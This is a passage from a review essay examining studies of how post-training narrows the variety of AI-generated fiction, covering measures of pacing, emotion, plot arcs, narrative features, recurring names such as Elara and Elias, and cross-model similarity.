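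Li and colleagues measured how evenly a story moves between topics. They embedded every sentence, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. A story that stays in one room and then skips ten years scores higher than one that moves in equal steps. For *New Yorker* stories, the human endings averaged 0.104, the base model 0.096, the SFT checkpoint 0.089, and the DPO and RLVR checkpoints 0.081. The final model's steps were slightly larger than the human ones on average, but more regular.

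For emotion, a classifier labeled each sentence, and Li and colleagues counted those that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity:

| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

The classifier chose the right category for only about two-thirds of test sentences. But if its errors affect human and machine text equally, they make the gap look smaller than it is. Sadness and warmth didn't decline after SFT, so tuning reduced only some emotions.

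The source of the passage also mattered less after tuning. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity varied by 17.8 percentage points across the three groups of human stories, but by 3.3 points across the final model's continuations of the same stories. *New Yorker* stories lost the most because they were already furthest from the model's usual style.

Li and colleagues argue that the final model went further than a good editor, who would remove excess emotion and smooth out erratic passages, because it overshot the human level of emotion and ended up well below it. Professional editors had also worked on the *New Yorker* stories, yet the final model's writing resembled those least.

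The measures of pacing and emotion apply within single stories and don't cover plot. Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers notice the flattening.

### Problems with the base model as a baseline

The base model's continuations were odd, which affects every comparison with them. Those for *New Yorker* passages averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, so some of this text was probably incoherent.

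They suggest that the base model's excess emotion came from emotional genres on the web. If so, the excess conflict should have appeared in all three groups of passages. Yet the base model's share of conflict sentences was 47% for *New Yorker* passages and only 12% and 10% for the other two groups, close to the human levels. Another possible explanation is that malformed text confused the classifier.

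The pacing result also depends on how much of the story the model had to write. When it wrote the last 60% of a *New Yorker* story, the score fell from 0.106 in the base model to 0.083 in the final model, but the score rose slightly for the last 10%, from 0.075 to 0.078.

The prompt also changed between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The base model received only the passage, while the tuned models received instructions, in a chat format, to continue it in the same style. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving the base model the instructions as plain text. For *New Yorker* passages, the variation in style across its stories dropped from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 without any further training. The final model's level was 0.37, so the instructions alone reproduced nearly 90% of the apparent loss from training. They had little effect on style for the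 other two groups, and they didn't make the pacing more even for any group.

Karouzos and colleagues' comparison with the base model may have a similar problem, because Longfei Yun and colleagues, whose 2025 study they cite, found that chat formatting itself reduced diversity.

Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints avoids most of these difficulties, because both receive the same instructions and write continuations of similar length. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote of the same passage. As a fraction of the base model's, variation in style was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR, so DPO removed more than half of the variation that remained after SFT. The stories also became more alike in how uneven their pacing was. The middle 90% of pacing scores ran from 0.052 to 0.146 after SFT and from 0.056 to 0.108 after DPO.

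Li and colleagues also compared base and final versions of three other models, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In all nine combinations of model and story source, the final version's writing had less conflict, surprise and curiosity, and more even pacing. Variation in style, however, rose in four of the nine. For *New Yorker* passages, these three base models had less than half the human variation in style, while the OLMo base model had several times the human level. OLMo's large loss of stylistic variety at SFT may therefore be due more to its unusual base model than to SFT in general. The three comparisons can't show which stage caused a change, because they include no intermediate checkpoints.

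### Where Elias and the lighthouse come from

Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's open training data for the origin of the words that recur in their 20,000 stories, generated by small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. The 11 words they identified are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse," and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories.

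The models draw on this stock unevenly. The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's, while Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

Human fiction doesn't explain these habits. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the models' stories. "Elara" appears in only 3 of 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit. The rates are also low in the fiction used to pretrain OLMo 3.

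That leaves the post-training data, which contain 78,958 stories by Hamilton and Mimno's count. Only 3.8% of them include any of the 11 words, and the rate differs by stage:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Li and colleagues cite this study as tracing the recurring names and settings to preference data, but the table can't establish that. The rate is higher in the DPO data, but about 70% of the stories with these words are in the SFT data. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answers. If the name Elias is equally common in the rejected answers, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use it more. The rate in the reinforcement learning data is even harder to interpret, because at that stage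 the model learns from its own answers.

The models' output is also much more concentrated than the data. "Elara" appears about 60 times as often in OLMo's output as in its post-training stories, and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models don't simply mimic the dominant patterns in their training data, and that a small dataset can have a very large influence.

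A less surprising possibility is that the model is copying its data faithfully. Most of the training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and many are fan fiction about existing characters. A model given only the words "Write a story" may rely on the few training stories that answered similarly open requests, and Elara and lighthouses may be common in those. Hamilton and Mimno give rates for all the stories together, so we can't tell from their counts whether this is the case.

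Many stories in the post-training data involve copyrighted characters, crude humor or adult content, which OLMo 3 rarely produces. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models away from such material and toward the safest stories in their training data, which would favor a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper. They leave the idea to future work, which could start by comparing accepted stories with rejected ones and by giving the same five prompts to the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints to see at which stage the lighthouses appear.

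### How much of the loss belongs to preference tuning

The two checkpoint studies disagree about which stage narrows fiction most. The table gives each change as a percentage of the variety that the model had when the stage began:

| Measure | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning between stories, Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | −56% | −15% |
| Distance in meaning between stories, Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | −49% | −18% |
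| Variance in style between continuations (Li and colleagues) | −17% | −55% |
| Average distance in style between continuations (Li and colleagues) | +14% | −36% |

Perhaps SFT mainly narrowed the stories' content, while DPO mainly narrowed their style. But the studies also differed in model size and temperature, and a passage from an existing story fixes much of the content before the model starts writing, which leaves SFT less to narrow.

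On story prompts, DPO accounts for 10% of the total loss of semantic diversity in the Think lineage and 15% in the Instruct lineage. These shares are probably too low, because some of the diversity lost at SFT was incoherent text. If incoherent text explains half of the SFT loss, DPO's shares rise to 18% and 25%, which is still a minority of the loss directly caused by DPO. DPO did cause most of the loss of stylistic diversity that Li and colleagues measured among continuations of the same passage.

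Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model family, and DPO may have a larger effect elsewhere. In Shypula and colleagues' comparison, DPO roughly halved the judged difference between stories from one Tulu 3 model.

OLMo 3's preference data also come largely from models. Many of the DPO pairs match a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged some of the others. The experiments therefore test preference tuning as a method but provide little evidence about the effect of human raters' tastes, such as typicality bias.

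Preference tuning may also have had an indirect effect through the SFT data. Some of the models that wrote those data, including GPT-4, had been preference-tuned. If that tuning had already narrowed their stories, SFT would have made OLMo's stories more alike too, as may have happened with text-davinci-002, and researchers comparing checkpoints would attribute the loss of variety to SFT. The name Elara is almost absent from human fiction but appears 108 times per million words in OLMo 3's post-training stories. This fits the account because it suggests that other models wrote many of those stories. To measure the indirect effect, researchers could train one copy of the base model on stories by people and another on stories by preference-tuned models, then train both on the same DPO data.

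## Studies that code machine-written stories by narrative features

Embedding distances show that stories grow more alike during post-training, but they don't show whether the plots do. Researchers can examine plots more directly by asking a fixed set of questions about every story and comparing the answers. The results depend on the questions, the coder and the prompts.

### Seven story arcs

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, studied how the protagonist's fortunes rise and fall. They took summaries of 819 recent, lesser-known films from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write its own summaries from each film's genre and disguised versions of its title and opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the human and machine summaries into seven arcs. Three people coded each summary,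 and their agreement was fairly good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62).

The most common arc in the human summaries was "man in a hole," in which the protagonist gets into trouble and finds a way out. GPT-4 used it more than half the time and rarely used arcs that end badly. A steady fall accounted for 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while a fall, a rise and a second fall accounted for 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's. A steady rise was more common in GPT-4's plots (13.0%) than in the human ones (4.4%).

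A pull toward happy outcomes fits the figures better than the idea that GPT-4 only exaggerated what is already common in human plots. Exaggeration should have made the steady rise rarer, since it is uncommon in human plots. Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be responsible, but they tested no base model. Film plots are also a poor stand-in for the mix of stories GPT-4 would have written before tuning.

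GPT-4 often failed to produce a particular arc even when the researchers asked for it, so its preferences alone don't explain the missing arcs. It produced the requested arc 54% of the time on average, but only 33% of the time for a steady fall, compared with 71% for "man in a hole." It also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human plots did, which left less room for suspense.

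Sorting stories into seven arcs, however, shows little about how similar their plots are. A story about a man who escapes from prison and one about a woman who saves her bakery may share an arc because both characters get out of trouble. Researchers need to ask many more questions about such stories to find out what else they have in common.

### How StoryScope found its questions

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) codes stories by 304 narrative features. It is the study behind the 404 Media article on tidy, over-explained AI fiction. The human-written stories are 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a dataset of copyrighted books. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that could have produced it. Five models then wrote a story for each prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. After 24 refusals,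 the corpus held 61,608 stories, including the published ones, with an average length of 4,753 words.

The researchers used GPT-5.1 to write the questions. They set aside 100 prompts, with six stories each, and had the model summarize every story in a structured form covering ten dimensions: agents, social networks, events, plot, structure, setting, time, revelation, perspective and style. The model then compared the summaries for each prompt, with the sources hidden, and noted where they differed. From these differences, it proposed questions with fixed answers that would help tell the sources apart. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.

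In an early trial, GPT-5.1 compared the full texts instead of summaries, and the questions it proposed were mostly about humor, vocabulary and imagery. Only 6 of the 20 most useful questions were the same in both versions.

Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story. Its answers were highly consistent across five repeated runs in a test (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two people also answered 240 questions about 12 stories. Their average agreement with Gemini, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, higher than their agreement with each other (0.74). Twelve stories are a small sample for checking a corpus of this size, and Gemini 3 Flash also coded stories it had written.

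Russell and colleagues trained a classifier based on decision trees to test whether the answers distinguish human from AI stories, using 257 questions about narrative and excluding 47 related to style. On unseen prompts, the classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 93.2%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages the scores for the human and AI classes. Labeling every story as AI would score only about 45%, even though five in six stories are AI-written.

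Adding the style questions raised the score to 96.0%. Length didn't explain the result, since the score was the same on a set of human and AI stories matched for length. Removing clichés and purple prose from 278 of Gemini's stories lowered the score for those stories only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Identifying the exact source from six options was harder. The classifier scored 68.4%, and its most common mistake was confusing one AI model with another.

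### What marks each side

Russell and colleagues identify 30 core features that separate human stories from those of all five models. The table shows some of them:

| Narrative feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is an inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
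| Characters' emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| The narration mostly names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |
| How explicit the theme is, from 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| How much the story jumps in time, from 1 to 5 | 2.40 | 2.12 |

These figures support the complaint about tidy endings and stated morals, but the difference between machine and human stories is one of degree, since more than half of the human stories also lack subplots and have a narrator who comments on the theme. The widest gap in the table is in how stories convey emotion, which is closer to style than to plot.

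The evidence about time is weaker. Human stories jump around in time more than machine-written ones, but the difference is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A classifier that used only the questions about time scored 62.0%, the lowest score for any of the nine narrative dimensions. One that used only the questions about characters scored 80.2%.

Individual models also have distinctive traits. Gossip or rumor moves the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Events in Claude's stories escalate less than those from any other source, and Gemini's stories have the tidiest endings.

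### Easy to separate, but how uniform?

A classifier can separate two groups of stories perfectly even if both groups are equally varied. If one writer always used the first person and another always used the third, a classifier could tell their stories apart by that feature alone, however many different plots each writer invented.

In the table, human stories present the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent 59% of the time and AI stories 38% of the time, a difference that helps a classifier tell them apart. But two randomly chosen human stories differ on this feature 48% of the time (2 × 0.59 × 0.41), and two AI stories 47% of the time, so the AI stories lean the other way but are not noticeably more uniform. The AI stories do vary less in the narrator's comments on the theme, where two human stories differ 50% of the time and two AI stories 35% of the time.

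Russell and colleagues also measure distances between stories, using the answers to all the narrative questions. On average, a model's center (the average of its stories) is 6.6 units from the human center and 4.3 from another model's. Individual stories are much farther from their own group's center, 33.2 units for human stories and 27.4 for the average model's. So the groups differ much less than the stories within each group do, and the classifier succeeds by adding up many small, consistent differences.

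The most quoted evidence for low diversity is a rarity score. For each test story, the researchers calculated the average distance to the 25 nearest stories in a pool drawn from other prompts, then converted that distance to a percentile. Human stories had a mean rarity of 0.71 and AI stories 0.49. The human story was the rarest of the six written to the same prompt in 57.8% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance.

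This comparison is uneven because five-sixths of the stories in the pool are by AI. Suppose all five models wrote alike, and human authors wrote different kinds of stories but were exactly as varied as a single model. An AI story would then have five times as many potential neighbors in the same amount of space, so its nearest 25 would be closer, and the human stories would look rarer without being more varied. The size of this effect depends on how many independent ways stories can differ. If there were 20, the distances between AI stories and their neighbors would be about 8% shorter. Sampling equal numbers of human stories and stories from a single model would remove the problem.

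Each group's spread around its own center is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how many neighbors a story has. By that measure, human stories are about 22% more spread out than the average model's. But this again compares one model with many authors, so it doesn't show that a model has less range than a typical author.

Even this measure may depend somewhat on the pool of stories. The researchers rescaled each feature by its overall spread before calculating distances. If they calculated that spread from the pooled human and AI stories, features that vary mainly among human stories count for more. For example, 29% of human stories and 8% of AI stories name emotions outright, so this feature would add 2.0 units to the variance of human stories. If the percentages were reversed, it would add only 1.1 units to the variance of AI stories.

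GPT-5.1 selected the questions by looking for differences, so it was less likely to include questions on which human and AI stories look much the same. Testing the classifier on new prompts makes the 93.2% a fair measure of how well these questions separate human from AI stories, but it doesn't make them a representative sample of what can vary in a story. Questions taken directly from narrative theory might produce smaller gaps.

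### Prompts made from finished stories

The human authors wrote their stories first and never saw the prompts, which were short descriptions of those stories given to the models. Gemini wrote the prompts and was instructed to convey each story's essence, theme and style, along with a situation and a conflict or question to explore.

One prompt calls for a story about Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist who helps the police with two cases of burned remains. The story has to show how the work challenges her academic detachment and changes how she sees the living and the dead. A model that follows this prompt closely will make the theme explicit, keep to a single line of events and end with a change in Brennan's understanding. StoryScope counts all three as marks of AI fiction. Part of the gap between human and AI stories may therefore come from models following prompts that summarize a theme,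 rather than from a general habit of writing this way.

Giving the same prompts to people and to models avoids this problem. A University of Washington study of animal stories did this, ScienceAlert reports, and found that the models wrote fewer female characters than people did. In GPT-5.1's stories, 65% of the characters were male. Claude had the highest share of female characters of any model, at 4%. The difference between people and models shows that the prompts alone don't determine the models' choices, at least for this feature. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) codes character more broadly, using eight pairs of categories from narratology, including stylization and wholeness, and finds both similarities and differences between human and AI stories.

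### An index of cross-model similarity

A shared prompt can also make the models' stories resemble one another. Sedaghat Payam (2026) tries to account for this in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, a reanalysis of StoryScope's data. The study covers 51,240 AI stories from the 10,248 prompts that all five models answered. It uses 213 features in seven dimensions, leaving out style, setting and a group of features that includes theme and references to other works.

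The method compares two distances. The first, D_same, is the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt. The second, D_matched, is the average distance between one model's story for that prompt and another model's stories for the three most similar other prompts. The Residual Convergence Index (RCI) is

RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

If stories from similar prompts are 0.50 apart and stories from the same prompt are 0.30 apart, the index is 0.40, because the second distance is 40% smaller than the first. The index averaged 0.409 over the seven dimensions, ranging from 0.326 for the treatment of time to 0.526 for perspective, and it was positive for every pair of models.

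Sedaghat Payam then left out the features that seemed most closely related to each prompt, as measured by the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the feature's description. The index fell only slightly, to .406. But the masking removed only about 2 of the 213 features per prompt, and a wider version removed about 11. The masking was also unreliable in borderline cases, where it matched Sedaghat Payam's own judgment 62% of the time. A prompt about a murder investigation affects the suspense, the characters' goals and the ending without mentioning any of them, so many of the prompts' effects probably remained in the index.

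The index can be positive even if the models have no habits in common. If five novelists with very different tastes all wrote from the prompt about the bioarchaeologist, each story would probably contain an investigation, a professional woman and a change of outlook. Their stories would be more similar to one another than to stories about a detective and a poisoned heiress, so the novelists' index would be positive too. The models' .409 would be informative if it could be compared with an index for human writers given the same prompts, but nobody has calculated one. Sedaghat Payam left out the human stories because the prompts came from them.

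The index can also miss strong convergence. The overtrained model that Paul Christiano described ended its stories at a wedding party whatever the prompt. If five models all did this, with small random variations, stories from the same prompt would be no more similar to each other than stories from different prompts, so the index would be about zero even though the stories were nearly identical.

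Differences between prompts appear to account for a good part of the index, which was lower when prompts were more closely matched. The most similar other prompt was often not very similar, with an average cosine similarity of .67. The index was .250 for the 690 prompts with a match at .75 or above, and .174 for the 383 with a match at .80 or above. Because these groups also contained different prompts, Sedaghat Payam declines to predict whether the index would reach zero for near-identical prompts.

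### When a second coder reads the stories

The reanalysis also tested how much the index depends on Gemini's answers. Sedaghat Payam chose 14 features, two from each dimension, and recoded 400 stories without seeing the prompts, the names of the models or StoryScope's values. The index for this sample was .380 with StoryScope's values and .187 with the new ones (95% confidence interval .137 to .239).

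The index fell partly because its formula divides the gap between the two distances by the larger one. The average gap shrank by only about a quarter, from 0.115 to 0.084, but the distances grew, from 0.138 to 0.320 for stories with the same prompt and from 0.253 to 0.404 for the matched stories. Either random errors in the new coding or a tendency for Gemini to give similar answers to stories that differed would have this effect.

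The two codings often disagreed on individual stories. They agreed 85.5% of the time about grammatical person, but only 34.5% of the time about how fully the ending closes the story, 29.0% about how explicit the causal links are, and 28.5% about whether the protagonist acts or merely reacts. The last three questions are close to what people mean by a tidy plot, so StoryScope's high overall agreement with human coders is weak evidence that it codes them reliably.

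The recoding can't show which set of answers is right, because only one person reviewed the AI-drafted labels and the original coding sheets no longer exist. Having several independent readers code closure and causation in a few hundred human and AI stories would help settle the question.

### Propp's functions in Chinese web fiction

*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) compares the order of events, which StoryScope's separate questions mostly leave out. Ma, Shi and colleagues adapted Propp's functions to Chinese web novels, a popular and highly conventional kind of serial fiction. After studying 100 novels in five genres, they settled on 34 functions. They expanded the role of Propp's donor, for example, to include the "golden finger," a special power or object that gives the hero an unusual advantage. They also added new functions, such as the hero's loss of memory.

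The researchers gave several models the same opening and had each continue it five times. They published coded sequences for three models and concluded that the continuations follow a standard battle plot that runs from an opening situation through a struggle to victory or defeat.

The published sequences support this only in part. Nine of the fifteen continuations contain a struggle, but only two contain all three steps in order. The edit distance used earlier for the bell and pirate stories gives a clearer picture:

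| Model | Average distance between its five continuations |
|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69 |

Doubao wrote almost the same story every time. Its continuations all have seven functions and differ only in whether the fourth is a struggle or a loss of memory. The other two models' continuations were farther apart on average than the bell story and the pirate story, which differ by 0.4. These estimates are rough because there are only five continuations per model, but they don't suggest that all three models follow a rigid template.

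The supplied opening also contributes to the similarities among the continuations. In it, a weakened hero hides in a cave and looks for a way out, a masked stranger appears, and a surge of energy wipes out the hero's memory. It is therefore unsurprising that seven of the fifteen continuations include memory loss and several turn to conflict. But all five of Doubao's continuations end with a donor, the hero's response and a new power, although the opening mentions no gift or benefactor. That pattern may come from the model or from the genre, where such gifts are common. Continuations of the same opening by web novelists would show which.

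Ma and colleagues attribute the repetition to the models' failure to understand narrative functions. In a separate test, the best models correctly labeled only 36% of the functions in two short human-written passages. But poor labeling doesn't explain repetitive writing, since many novelists who couldn't name Propp's functions still invent different plots.

Models may also give less weight to plot than to style. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models 200 story requirements, divided equally among events, style, character and setting, and had them choose 20. Over 2,880 runs, the models chose style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements. Instructions to be creative didn't change how often they chose style, but made them choose events 19% less often. Choosing from a list is not the same as writing a story, so this is only a hint about why the wording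 might vary more than the plot.

### One plot for 236 nationalities

The prompts in StoryScope and the opening in the Chinese study both supply much of the story. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, gave the model much more freedom. They asked GPT-4o mini to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and replaced "Norwegian" with other nationalities. They found usable adjectives for 236 of the 252 countries and territories on their list and generated 50 stories for each, or 11,800 in all.

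Most of the stories read for the study have the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or village, or comes back to it from the city. The community has lost touch with its traditions, or a developer threatens it. The protagonist organizes a festival or another community event, and the place revives. In one story set in Ghana, young people absorbed in their phones have forgotten the old dances, and the protagonist teaches the dances to them again. The Norwegian stories add fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines."

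The stories change the setting to match the nationality but mostly keep the same plot. Rettberg and Wigers point out that well-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, the Ash Lad, leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom, and he never goes back to save the village.

The study relies on close reading supported by word counts rather than systematic coding. The researchers read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many others, usually finding little new after the first ten from a country. They don't report what share of the 11,800 stories follows the plot, so readers can't compare how common it is with its frequency in stories by other models or human writers. Human writing can be just as formulaic. The researchers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark television films in which 40%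 of the heroines return to their hometown.

The prompt may also lead to this plot, since anyone asked for a "Norwegian story" with no further guidance might reasonably write about heritage and tradition. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. Their dataset includes 50 stories requested without a nationality, which allow a partial test. If those stories also revolve around a festival that saves a village, asking for a nationality can't fully explain the plot.

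### What remains after removing the local color

Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, measure how much of a story changes with the nationality of the children it is written for. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for each of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, or 120,625 stories in total.

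The researchers trained a classifier to predict the nationality from the text. For GPT-4o mini's stories, it was nearly perfect, with an F1 of 0.968. They then ranked words by how strongly each was associated with a nationality and hid them, starting with the strongest. Once they had hidden 11% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other models, the figure ranged from 9% to 17%. Hiding the same number of random words reduced the classifier's performance less.

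They then compared the remaining text. Stories for different nationalities shared more four-word sequences after the masking than they did before it or after random masking. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. Among GPT-4o mini's masked stories on a topic, the overlap between two nationalities was 83% of the overlap within a single nationality, so changing the nationality made the wording only slightly less similar.

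Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural markers into a shared template. The 83% figure is good evidence for this, but the 11% figure is less striking because it is a share of the combined vocabulary of all 193 nationalities. Those words could make up a much larger share of the words in any one nationality's stories. The classifier was also trained only on complete stories. One trained on the masked texts might still find clues to the nationality, since stories for the same nationality remained somewhat more alike.

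The study also measures shared phrases rather than plots. Even after masking, the average overlap in four-word runs was low, at about 2% for GPT-4o mini. Children's stories written by people tend to open with stock phrases too. Coding the events in a sample of these stories and in human stories written to the same prompts would show whether the shared template extends to the plot.

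## Studies that compare whole plots and recurring plot elements

Researchers who code stories with fixed questions find only the similarities they thought to ask about. Comparing plots directly avoids this limit. A researcher can have a model finish the same story many times and look for events that recur, or ask readers which of two stories has a plot closer to that of a third.

### Events that keep recurring

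In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's final reply and had it write 100 endings. In every one, the policeman gives directions or walks the man to the station. He tells the man to take the second left in 50 endings and the second right in 18, and he mentions a bakery in 16.

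To measure this kind of repetition, they devised the Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind"). They cut a story into equal segments, of 50 words for stories from a Reddit forum and 30 words for Wikipedia plot summaries. After each segment, a model reads the story so far and writes 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains a plot element similar to each later segment of the original, ignoring names, particular objects and exact dates. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of continuations written after segment *j* that echo segment *i*, the score of segment *i* is

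SGᵢ = −Σⱼ 0.9ʲ log *p*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ

summed over every cut before segment *i*. A low score means that the model keeps producing the same element. The factor 0.9ʲ gives early cuts more weight, because an element that appears when the model has read very little is more automatic.

Suppose 5 of the 20 continuations written after the first segment echo the third segment, and 10 of the 20 written after the second segment also echo it. The negative natural logarithms of these proportions, 0.25 and 0.5, are 1.39 and 0.69, and their weighted average gives the third segment a score of 1.06.

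In one of GPT-4's stories, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota crashed into a lamp post, discovers a driver inside and later visits a scientist's laboratory. GPT-4 often put a driver in the car even when given only the opening, but it sent the investigator to a laboratory only when given much more of the story. The score therefore penalizes the driver more heavily.

GPT-4 matches plot elements loosely. For example, one segment of an alien abduction story explains that the aliens are slender because their planet has weak gravity. GPT-4 found an echo of this segment in a continuation where the captives notice the ship's low gravity, build up their strength and overpower the crew. The two passages share a premise, but their stories could have very different plots.

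### Does the score track plot?

Four people judged 20 pairs of plot segments using the same instructions as GPT-4. GPT-4's answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.07 for the compression ratio. But 20 pairs is a small test, and the people agreed with one another only modestly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.33). When Xu and colleagues had LLaMA-3 paraphrase ten human-written stories, the stories' scores fell by only 4% on average, so the score doesn't depend much on wording.

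*GENIE* (2026) gives clearer evidence of why embeddings do poorly at this task. In that study, language models rewrote one feature of a story at a time. Rewriting the setting changed the story's embedding distance from other stories by 0.81 standard deviations, rewriting the style by 0.68, and rewriting the plot by only 0.22. The plot rewrites often altered other features too, so the effect of plot alone may be smaller still. The study's own score compares stories by the answers to questions written for each prompt, and rewriting the plot changed it by 0.71.

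The Sui Generis score also correlates somewhat with how surprising readers find a story. Four people read nine LLaMA-3 stories segment by segment and rated how surprising each of the 159 segments was. The rank correlation between the scores and the average ratings was 0.55. Ratings and scores matched best at the extremes, while readers mostly found segments with middling scores mildly surprising. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test on human-written stories.

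### Human stories against a model's continuations

The main comparison used 50 forum stories and 50 summaries of television episodes from 2023, along with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-70B wrote from the same openings or prompts. Human stories scored much higher in both sets, and more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's.

A gap of that size depends partly on how the score handles elements with no echoes. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the highest scores in the published examples are 13.82, the negative logarithm of one in a million, so the software apparently substitutes one in a million for zero. A segment with one echo in every batch of 20 scores 3.00, and it would score almost 11 points higher with none. Yet an element with a 5% chance of appearing in any continuation will be absent from 36% of batches of 20.

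The score is less reliable when it uses fewer continuations, as Xu and colleagues found when they had GPT-4 write a story by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring of 100 possible segments. With 20 continuations at each cut, the story scored as high as a human one. With 100, it scored 6.4 points below the human story written to the same prompt. Using more continuations takes more calls to a model, and even with 20, a ten-segment story takes 910 calls.

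The same ceiling affects a finding about pacing. Xu and colleagues calculated how often a story's score falls by more than half from one segment to the next. This measure averaged 8% to 11% for the models' stories and 0.4% to 4% for the human ones. They attribute the difference to the models' stories rushing past their surprises. The examples they read support this explanation, but a human story has few such drops if nearly all its segments score close to the ceiling of 13.82.

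A more basic problem with the comparison is that the score measures both human and model stories against continuations written by a model. A high score for a human story therefore means that the model wouldn't have written it, but other people might have. In one human story, everyone in an apartment building finds a note under the door. The neighbors' notes say "Duck" until the last neighbor appears with one that says "Goose." The ending scored 13.82, although other writers who know the children's game might well have thought of the same joke.

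The result shows that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 rarely recreate human-written plots. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes it as showing that such plots are rarely recreated, without limiting the claim to those models. To measure variety among people, researchers would need to have 20 people finish each story, and most of them would probably have Kafka's policeman give directions too.

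Scoring one model against another addresses a narrower concern, that model stories score low only because the same model wrote the continuations. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for 40 of LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by just 0.6 points for the summaries and 1.6 for the forum stories. Both models are now old, and although *GENIE* covers newer ones, it compares their stories only with those of other models, so it doesn't show how newer models compare with human writers.

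### Asking which story is closer

Counting echoes also does not capture how events are connected. In one story, Alice survives a shipwreck and starts living life to the fullest. In another, she is already living life to the fullest when a shipwreck nearly kills her. The stories contain the same elements, but most readers would say their plots differ.

For *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, a competition on narrative similarity, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) showed readers a reference story and two candidates and asked which candidate was closer to the reference. In the reference story of their training example, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. In one candidate, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses his engagement ring and Karen returns it. Alex's story is closer because a stranger solves the problem, as in Anna's.

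Readers were asked to consider the abstract theme, course of action and outcome, weighting each as they saw fit, and to ignore style, names and setting. The format avoids a problem with rating scales, where readers rarely agree on what a 3 out of 5 means.

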